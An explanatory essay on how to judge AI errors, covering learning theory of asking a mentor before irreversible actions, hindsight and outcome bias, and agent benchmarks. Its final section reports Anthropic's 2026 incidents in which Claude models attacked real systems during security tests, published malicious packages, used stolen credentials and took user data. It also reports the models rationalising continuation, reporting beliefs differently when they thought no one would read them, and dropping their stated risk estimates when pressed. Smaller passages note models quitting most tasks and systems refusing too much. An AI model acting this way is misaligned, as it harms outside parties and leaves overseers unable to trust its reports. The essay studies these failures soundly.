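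The objection is right about any rule based only on the harm of acting. It is weaker against the calculation for the unfamiliar shadow, which also included the downside of a needless flag. Far-fetched disasters remain a problem because one can imagine them following from inaction as well. It is sensible to count only severities supported by some evidence, such as a known mechanism or a similar past accident. People can still disagree about what counts as evidence, much as courts disagree about what was foreseeable. If a system can ask someone who knows the stakes, it may not have to decide alone.

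Researchers do not yet know how to turn such ranges into general guarantees. In its learning-theory agenda, AISI, the British institute that runs the Alignment Project, asks whether theory can put an upper limit on the harm a system's mistakes could cause, given assumptions about an attacker's power, and says it knows of no earlier work on this question. It also asks what to do when a system can't identify the true reward exactly, and whether lower and upper estimates could be close enough together to rule out catastrophic actions. For the patient with a 1% risk, the estimates are too far apart to rule out either choice, because the expected harm from clearing could be lower than from flagging or much higher. If evidence narrowed the severity to between 100 and 1,000, the expected harm would be at least 1 from clearing and 0.99 from flagging, which would rule out clearing.

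## Avoiding irreparable errors by asking for help

A system that can't tell how harmful an error would be may still be able to ask somebody what to do. Most learning systems with proven guarantees instead try things and learn from the results. Those guarantees are far too lenient when an error can't be repaired, because a system can meet them and still make such an error while it learns.

### What a vanishing average permits

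The guarantees usually concern regret, the amount by which a learner's total reward falls short of that of a reference policy (a rule for choosing actions). The learner succeeds if its average regret per round approaches zero. Suppose that in T operations a surgical robot makes √T fatal errors that the reference policy would have avoided. That is 1,000 deaths in a million operations and 10,000 in a hundred million. The rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% and keeps approaching zero, so the robot meets the standard even though the number of deaths keeps growing.

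Researchers normally rule such cases out by assumption. Some assume that the learner can get from any situation to any other, so it can undo every mistake. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives an example where this fails, a steep slope that a machine can go down but may not be able to climb again. Others assume that the world resets after every attempt, or compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its present position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under that comparison, an agent in a trap counts as acting optimally because nothing it could do there would help.

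They also prove that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action earns near-maximal rewards forever. The agent has to keep trying everything, including actions that would destroy it, because any untried action might be the best one.

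*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the simplest case in which no learner can succeed alone. In one world, action *a* earns 1 in every round, while action *b* leads to a trap that earns 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that starts with *a* with probability q is ruined with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, so in one of them its chance of ruin is at least half. An agent with no other information can't rule out this error, but an agent that could have asked someone who knew which world it was in could have avoided it.

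### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build a model of learning around such questions. In each round t, the agent sees an input x_t and either chooses an action y_t itself or queries a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The agent's chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

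μ_1(x_1, y_1) × μ_2(x_2, y_2) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding an irreparable error in each round has an excellent average payoff, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without such an error, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000.

Regret in this model is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor would have avoided catastrophe with probability 99% and the agent does so with probability 97%, the regret is 0.02. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, rather than average regret, to go to zero as T grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero, since an agent that always asks is safe but saves the mentor no work.

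A query helps in later rounds only if the answer carries over to other inputs. The paper therefore assumes local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. In words, using the mentor's answer to a similar case changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the cases.

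*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model and gives the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on X-rays, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. Suppose a radiologist has told the agent that a patient with a 3 mm spot can wait a year for another scan, and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot that is otherwise the same. If L is 0.01 per millimetre (an invented figure), reusing the advice adds at most 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe. With an 8 mm spot, it could add up to 0.05, so the agent should ask again.

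The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on them, and the guarantee covers every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. Nobody has to supply severity labels, since the mentor's choices reflect what the mentor knows about the danger. Severity still matters through L, which limits how quickly the danger can change between cases. The agent doesn't need to know L, but its regret bound is proportional to L, so a maker who wants a figure for the risk has to estimate L.

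### Why asking too rarely is fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone is not enough. For any agent whose query rate goes to zero, there are payoffs and a mentor for which the expected regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe while the agent is almost certain to cause one.

The proof divides a line of possible inputs into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle. The agent can't infer from one section which action is safe in the next. Suppose there are a million inputs, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and L is 1. The wrong action then has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. But the agent makes no queries in at least 9,000 sections, where it can only guess. It guesses wrong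 on about 450,000 inputs, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The policy of guessing in this example is reckless, even though no single guess looks reckless. It is also easy to fix. If the agent knew where the sections began and ended, it could be as safe as the mentor by making one query in each, which would cover only 1% of the inputs. The theorem rules out a query rate that falls towards zero, because on a longer run the line can have more sections than the agent asks questions. It doesn't rule out a small constant rate, which a hospital might gladly accept.

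### When the mentor's policy is learnable

Plaut and colleagues prove, however, that regret and the query rate both go to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the standard setting, where errors are never catastrophic. In one version of the result, an opponent can choose the inputs, but the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes such an opponent can force on the best learner. The other version needs only a finite VC dimension, but it assumes that no small set of inputs is too likely.

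Their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. On randomly chosen rounds, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. On the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and checks the action it proposes. If the mentor has chosen the same action for a sufficiently similar input, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the danger of each one.

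Suppose each input is a single number, such as the size of a spot. The bounds are then as follows, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Rounds | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 × L | 0.01 × L | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 0.00000001 × L | 0.0001 × L | 1% |

The number of mistakes grows, but the danger of each shrinks faster. This is more lenient than KWIK, which counts any inaccurate answer as a failure. An error can be reasonable on an input close to one the mentor has already handled, but a guess on an input far from any the mentor has handled is avoidable if the mentor is available to ask.

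The figures get much worse with more features. With ten numbers per input and a million rounds, the agent would query on about 72% of rounds, and the total added risk would be about 0.52 × L. Reducing that risk to 0.01 × L would take 10⁴² rounds. The theorem proves that this kind of safe learning is possible, but its bounds are too weak for any hospital to rely on.

### Learning where some states are traps

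An agent that only avoids catastrophe is not much use, so in the 2025 extension it also has to earn rewards. Its actions determine which situations it meets next, and it can never leave some of them. Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as how much less total reward it earns than the mentor would on a separate path from the same starting point. If the mentor would have gone to "Heaven", which earns 1 in every round, and the agent goes to "Hell", which earns 0, the agent's regret over T rounds is almost T. They prove that the regret is at most (T + 1) times the total added danger from the catastrophe model. As T grows, that danger goes to zero, so the average regret per round does too, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help again goes to zero.

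This regret counts an irreparable harm only if it lowers the agent's rewards. If a patient dies and the robot moves on to the next operation as before, the death affects only one of T rounds, so it barely changes the average when T is large, as with the older guarantees. The maker has to include such harms in the reward or rely on the catastrophe guarantee, which the same algorithm satisfies.

In Kosoy's earlier approach, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how an advisor behaves. The advisor must be "sane", which means it never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because a sane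 advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent lets the advisor act and watches. In the example with the swapped actions, neither action passes this check at first, so the agent delegates once and learns from the advisor's action which world it is in.

Kosoy's agent can end up performing better than its advisor, whereas the agent in the other two papers aims only to match its mentor. In a world without traps, even an advisor who acts at random counts as sane. But the method requires finitely many states and hypotheses, and its bounds grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. Having 100 hypotheses multiplies the bounds by about 1,000. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the research institute Kosoy was associated with, acknowledges that the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

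### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers the case where an agent has nobody to ask. The agent can abstain, which always earns 0 and teaches it nothing, or commit to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It knows that committing is beneficial for one familiar kind of input, and the reward for committing can change by at most L for each unit of distance from that input.

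An agent in this model needs caution, because committing in the first round without looking at the input can give it infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough. But caution has limits, because if every input is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out whether committing would help.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on any input farther than ln T from the familiar one, where T is the number of rounds. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes and commits in each until the results show that committing there is harmful. With a million rounds, the distance is about 14, so no single trial can lose much more than 14 × L. If the inputs come independently from one fixed source, the average regret goes to zero.

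A loss of 14 × L is small compared with a million rounds, but it could still be a death. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a given number of rounds, since a long enough run can make up for any loss. Their agent also has to observe how bad each result was, unlike the mentor's agent. Their algorithm therefore suits a trading program with a limited budget better than a surgical robot. It also assumes that abstaining is harmless, which often isn't true in medicine.

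### When trying an unknown action is reasonable

These results support a rule for judging fault. Trying an unknown action is reasonable only if its harm can be undone or no help was available. A maker who could have arranged for help without much trouble can't use the lack of help as an excuse. If the system can't ask anyone and doing nothing is also dangerous, it has to guess which option is less dangerous, and that guess may be reasonable even if it turns out badly.

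Makers of software agents can often tell in advance which actions would be irreversible, and so when an agent should ask for help. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies agents' actions by whether anyone can reverse them. It also defines a measure of how reversible a task is, which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the task begins.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested whether agents built on language models look or ask before such actions. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match. When the search showed only one of them, along with a count of two, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 54% of runs across tasks like this one. When it listed both, they went ahead in 20%. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, never went ahead in either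 case.

But when the search returned one match and gave no sign of another, the newest models acted without asking in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent will act without asking equally often whether one record matches or two do, if everything it is allowed to look up is the same in both cases. This is the same problem as Kosoy's swapped actions. The agent could avoid the error only by asking every time, even when there is just one reservation. Whoever built the search tool could have prevented the error far more easily by making the tool count or list every match, so the fault is mainly theirs.

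Asking for help can reduce risk without making a model much less helpful. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and serious risks. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit when they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Its helpfulness hardly changed, but it had been only about 1 out of 3. Quitting so often would be a much greater burden on ordinary tasks, which a model would usually complete safely.

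### A mentor worth asking

Every guarantee that involves a mentor is only as good as the mentor. A doctor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal mistake per case is very safe, but has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million cases without one. Because that chance is almost zero, an agent measured against it can have almost no regret and still be certain to kill someone. Plaut and colleagues suggest that when an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. They also prove a version of the guarantee that adds up the chances of a fatal mistake in each case, instead of multiplying the chances of avoiding one. This version is more useful here because it limits how many deaths the agent adds to the ten or so that the doctor would cause anyway.

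The theory also assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input. The study in which radiologists disagreed with a quarter of their own earlier readings suggests that they don't. And the person giving instructions may be wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. Blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut these over-corrections by about 72%.

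### Measuring similarity and choosing the class

An agent that asks only about unfamiliar inputs has to recognise them. The algorithms assume that the agent can measure distances between inputs perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, but existing detectors are far from perfect.

The measure of similarity also has to reflect danger. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same, and local generalization would fail. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better measure would place the two far apart. That is true, but somebody would have to know about the jump to build that measure, and the agent needs protection from dangers like a jump nobody knows about. Dropping the assumption of local generalization doesn't help, because the agent might then have to avoid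 every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues had shown to be impossible in general.

Finally, the mentor's policy has to be in the class the maker chose. If it isn't, the similarity check still limits the danger of each mistake, but mistakes may no longer be rare. In the example with a million rounds, a class whose best policy disagrees with the mentor on 1% of inputs could lead to 10,000 mistakes instead of 100. The total added risk could then be as high as L, a hundred times the earlier figure.

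Agents that rely on a list of hypotheses can fail more abruptly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports experiments in which agents that started out badly wrong about the risk treated the world as mostly safe, repeatedly chose a high-reward option that was a trap, and had high rates of catastrophe. But a more cautious design received substantially less reward in a relatively safe setting. AISI lists as an open question whether any algorithm can make average regret approach zero when the world contains traps and the truth may lie outside the hypothesis class.

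## How knowing the outcome distorts the judgment

Whether an error was avoidable depends on what the system and its makers could have known beforehand, but people rarely examine an error until it has hurt somebody. Suppose a patient with the smoker's X-ray had a 0.5% chance of cancer. A reviewer who knows that he did have cancer might put that chance at 5%. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning it. Another reviewer might accept the 0.5% figure but show outcome bias, rating the decision to clear him as worse than the same decision about a patient who stayed healthy. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch report in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the two biases independently affect how people evaluate decisions.

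### How likely it seems afterwards

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) had students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. Others were also told that one of the outcomes had happened, which was usually false. Students who read only the account gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those told of a British victory gave 57%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. For example, students told of a British victory gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from their defeats.

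Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success from 2021 and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) notes that reviews have also found hindsight bias to differ in size between almanac questions, real events and case histories.

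Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the bias on a decision that used Hand's formula. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about whether a city should pay someone to operate a new drawbridge in winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would cause $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%. Twenty-five students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, and 24% chose to hire the operator. The other 51 heard almost the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and 57% found the city liable for not hiring one.

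The students at the hearing were probably right. One witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge.

It is less clear which bias misled the students at the trial. Among students who favoured the operator, the average estimate of the flood's probability was 16% at the hearing and 18% at the trial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some students at the trial may have decided that the city was liable and then picked a number above 10% to match. Kamin and Rachlinski still think hindsight bias drove the verdicts.

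Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* gives some support to that view. In the main scenario, a farmer skips flood protection for her workers' lodgings and refurbishes the kitchens instead. Some participants read that a flood then killed a worker and two children, while others read that the river stayed low. Those who read about the flood thought the farmer had had less reason to expect a dry year, and this difference largely accounted for their harsher view of her negligence. But when other participants saw both versions side by side, about 80% gave probabilities for the two that were within five points of each other. Most people therefore don't seem to believe that the outcome should affect their estimate.

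Legal training does not remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study that found the bias in judges' assessments of negligence. *Hindsight bias and law*, a systematic review by Harley, Connolly and Bernstein, identifies five affected areas of law, including medical malpractice.

### When everyone knows the odds

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people the odds in order to isolate outcome bias. In one case, a doctor decides on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), 20 students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. People also rated bets on a fair roulette wheel more highly when the bets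 won, even though the bettor could not have had private information.

Most of the students Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes should not count, yet their ratings still depended on the outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the surgery experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Knowing the outcome shifted ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not matter.

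*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, included a case in which the worse decision ended well. People rated the decision to operate higher when the operation had an 8% death rate and succeeded (1.66) than when it had a 2% death rate and killed the patient (0.88).

### Why warnings look clearer than they were

After an accident, investigators look for missed warnings and often find them. Suppose an AI agent schedules a million hospital appointments a year and makes ten disastrous errors. Its logs show the warning "record incomplete" before nine of them. An investigator who reads only the logs for those ten errors may conclude that the staff ignored an obvious warning.

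But suppose the same warning also appeared before 2% of the appointments that went well, which is about 20,000 appointments. With A for a disaster and W for a warning,

P(A | W) = P(W | A) P(A) / [P(W | A) P(A) + P(W | not A) P(not A)].

If disasters happen in one appointment in 100,000 and a warning precedes 90% of them, a million appointments include 9 disasters with a warning. If the same warning also appears in 20,000 appointments without a disaster, the chance of disaster after a warning is about 1 in 2,200. The warning makes a disaster 45 times as likely as usual, but it is still a false alarm more than 99.9% of the time. If disasters happened in one appointment in 1,000 instead, the same warning would mean a 4.3% chance, or about 1 in 23. Knowing that a warning preceded 90% of disasters is therefore not enough to establish how alarming it should have been.

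A warning that is nearly always false may still be worth checking. If a disaster causes a loss of 500,000, the expected loss after each warning is about 225, so skipping a check that costs 20 would be negligent by Hand's formula. If the disaster causes a loss of only 20,000, the expected loss is 9, and skipping the check is reasonable.

### Blaming people and machines

People may also judge the same error differently depending on who made it. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants considered hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. For their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*, César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to humans and machines in dozens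 of scenarios and found that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

These findings could suggest opposite results in a case like the Tempe crash, where both the software and the operator failed. Jurors might blame the operator too much and the software's maker too little, or they might judge the software mainly by the death it caused, which would make outcome bias worse. Hypothetical cases can't show which would happen in a real trial.

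### Language models as judges

A language model could review errors instead, but it might have the same bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tests for this bias by giving a model a true value that independent evaluators don't know and checking whether the model's answer shifts towards it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study from this year in which models' comparisons of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome, consistent with hindsight bias.

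Jhang's own experiments included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. To test for hindsight bias, a model estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate conversation, it learned the outcome and tried to reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone. Only one of 45 planned tests, which covered five types of bias, confirmed an effect as large as Jhang had decided in advance would matter. That test measured how far an older model, gpt-oss-120b, fell short of certainty about an outcome it had just learned, which is not hindsight bias. The evidence on current models is therefore limited.

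Telling a model to disregard what it knows may not work. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Including a person's race and gender moved its answers by an average of 3.85 units on a log-odds scale. The average difference rose to 4.64 units when they told it to ignore those facts, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided had it not known them. Letting the model consult a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the facts did work. They did not test knowledge of outcomes, but the same approach should suit an error review, since a fresh copy is easy to create.

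A fresh copy of the model may still know the outcome from training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a check for this in stock forecasts. The model is given only a company and a date and must say whether the share price went up or down. The check measures how much probability the model puts on either answer instead of on "unknown". Searches can also leak outcomes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a search limited to articles from before a certain date can return later information, because publication dates are hard to establish and pages change. The paper found that such leaks made little difference to its results, but one leaked page could spoil the review of a single accident.

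### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias seems to do little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge tell some of the students at the trial to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of the students told this, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who weren't. Conklin (2022), in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, quotes an earlier study's conclusion that the search for effective remedies had been "largely unsuccessful".

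Kneer and Skoczeń had more success with some methods. When people estimated the flood's probability before learning the outcome, the outcome's effect on their judgments of negligence fell from 0.61 to 0.46 standard deviations, though the drop could be due to chance. The effect became too small to detect when people saw both possible endings before being told which had happened, and when an expert witness testified that the chance of a flood had been 5%. Even with that testimony, over half the participants put the chance above 5%, and people still wanted to punish the farmer more if the flood had come.

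A real trial is harder, because the two sides' experts may disagree about the probability and both know what happened. A forecast the maker recorded before release avoids this problem. It should give the expected error rate and the precautions the maker rejected, with reasons. The maker has an incentive to understate the error rate, but a long run of cases can expose that. If the maker forecast 10 failures in 100,000 cases and there were 50, bad luck would not plausibly explain the difference.

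Investigators can also keep the outcome from the people who assess the error. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss splitting trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear the outcome, but jurors would guess that there had been an accident. Hiding the outcome is easier with X-rays. A hospital could mix the smoker's image with 200 others from the same month and ask 20 radiologists to read them all. If 18 of them mark the tumour, the radiologist who missed it was probably careless, but if only two do, he or she probably wasn't. About the usual share of the images should come from diseased patients, because radiologists who expect many tumours will look harder for them. The 20 radiologists should also see only what was on file on the day of the error, so the hospital has to preserve a copy of it.

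Mixing failures with matched successes can make a warning look almost decisive. If an investigator pairs the ten scheduling disasters with ten ordinary appointments, the warning will appear in nine of the disasters and probably none of the ordinary appointments. This correctly shows that the warning was informative, but it hides how rare disasters are, so assessors also need to know that ordinary appointments outnumber disasters by about 100,000 to one.

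Changing the law to compensate for the bias is less promising. Using a mathematical model of auditors' liability, *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) finds that auditors who expect biased judges will probably take excessive care. Capping damages, or holding auditors liable only for gross negligence, generally doesn't solve this. Makers of AI systems might respond to biased courts similarly, for example by having their systems refuse too many cases.

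### Standards written after the event

After a bad accident, engineers often write a technical standard that would have prevented it. Holding the defendant to that standard would mean judging their care with hindsight. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported American cases and found that technical standards, like industry custom, rarely settle a case by themselves. A standard's weight depends partly on whether it reflects what people knew at the time.

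A later standard can still be useful evidence. Hurwitz and Lu describe courts using standards to work out who knew what and when, and whether a precaution was feasible. If a committee published a standard in 2027 but circulated a draft with the same requirement in 2025, the draft could help show that a maker should have known about the danger in 2026. The published version alone would be much weaker evidence.

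American federal courts apply a similar rule to a defendant's own improvements. A plaintiff can't use them to prove negligence but can use them to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to repair a dangerous product for fear of seeming to admit fault.

### When the outcome is evidence

Ignoring outcomes entirely would also be a mistake. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four indistinguishable wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge can properly raise the estimate of their chances in such a war, for example from two in four to three in five. Baron and Hershey likewise accept that a bad outcome can be evidence about what the decision-maker knew, if the person judging doesn't already have that information. In their surgery example, the outcome provides no such evidence because everyone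 already knows the risk is 8%.

The law sometimes uses outcomes in this way. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, discusses disputes over whether a school's plan for a disabled child was "reasonably calculated" to provide an appropriate education. Parents often bring test results showing that the child made no progress. Those results came after the plan, but they may reveal a weakness it had from the start.

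Suppose 90% of makers test their systems well and have one disaster per 100,000 cases, while the other 10% test badly and have one per 1,000. If a maker's system causes a disaster in its very first case, the chance that the maker tested badly rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.00001) ≈ 92%.

But if the system has handled 100,000 cases and this is its only disaster, the maker almost certainly tested well, because a badly tested system would have had about 100 disasters. A court that hears only about the disaster can't tell these situations apart.

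The 92% figure is a reason to examine the maker's test records, but even a figure that high does not establish negligence. The records may show that the maker did everything a careful developer would have done and was one of the unlucky 8%.

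## Reconstructing what an AI agent could have known

A developer's test records show how careful the developer was in general, but not what its system could have known just before doing harm. Investigators can come close to recreating that moment for an AI agent, which a court can't do for a human defendant. A log preserves the agent's actions and much of its written reasoning, and investigators can restart a copy from any point to test whether one more warning would have made a difference. Anthropic did this in 2026, after its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests.

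### Two verdicts on the same incidents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and find hidden information, called the flag. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

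Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes incidents the company found in 141,006 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of Python packages. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked and took user data from a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped once it identified the target as real.

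The July report called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, where alignment means how reliably the models act as intended. It said the false prompt had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company admitted it had been too confident about the models' beliefs, given that its only evidence was the models' own statements.

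Anthropic knew about the harm in both the July and September reports, so hindsight alone doesn't explain why the September verdict was harsher. The main difference is that the September report tested the models' stated beliefs, which the July report had more or less accepted.

### Was the belief supported?

The simplest method is to read the reasoning the model wrote between actions. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that one site "smells like the REAL internet" and that, if it was, publishing the package there would not be okay. In its next piece of reasoning, it decided it was probably in a simulation. It later assumed that the security scanners that ran its package were scripted actors. By Anthropic's count, the model clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. In 72% of cases it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it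 ignored the question.

To test whether the model could have read the evidence better, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems.

The gap between 1% and 79% is weaker evidence of negligence than it looks. The copies were asked a direct question, while the original model was working on something else. The original had also read that there was no internet access, and security exercises often include realistic details. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would bring the odds down to about even. But the signs might not be independent, since a good replica would reproduce many of them at once. A reasonable agent could therefore have seen quite a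 lot of evidence that the internet was real and still thought a simulation more likely.

Mythos 5's handling of the evidence is harder to excuse. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation can still notice when a result contradicts that belief, but Mythos 5 often treated such results as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

Another method is to pause the transcript and ask the model a question. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of answers that it might affect real systems. As the transcript grew, the figure fell, and it was near zero by the time the model published the package. The transcript then got too long, so the software running the test replaced it with a summary, and the figure rose to about 40%.

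The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers described as private notes. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence.

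Such contradictions show that some of the answers can't be honest reports of a stable belief, but they don't show which ones. Anthropic found that rewording a question often changed the answer, so the percentages depend partly on how the questions were worded.

The researchers also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) for which the written reasoning described the environment as simulated, the translation contained a signal that it was real. A second tool checks whether internal activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word. It found such activity for words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

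This is weak evidence of hidden doubt, because the translation tool can produce false details and the second difference is small. Some translations of the model's answers described it as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that this may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

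### Would a different belief have changed the action?

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, making it doubt this should have made it attack less. The researchers tested this by editing the transcript, restarting the model from that point and letting it take five turns. When they added signs of a real system just as the model was about to commit to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs.

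The stated belief therefore had little to do with the choice, at least over that range, but certainty did matter. When the researchers added a line flatly stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 seems to have acted as if it could go ahead unless somebody proved that the target was real.

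Reminding the model which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% if it had taken one turn since, and 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The fact that a model read a warning is therefore poor evidence that the warning still affects what it does many actions later.

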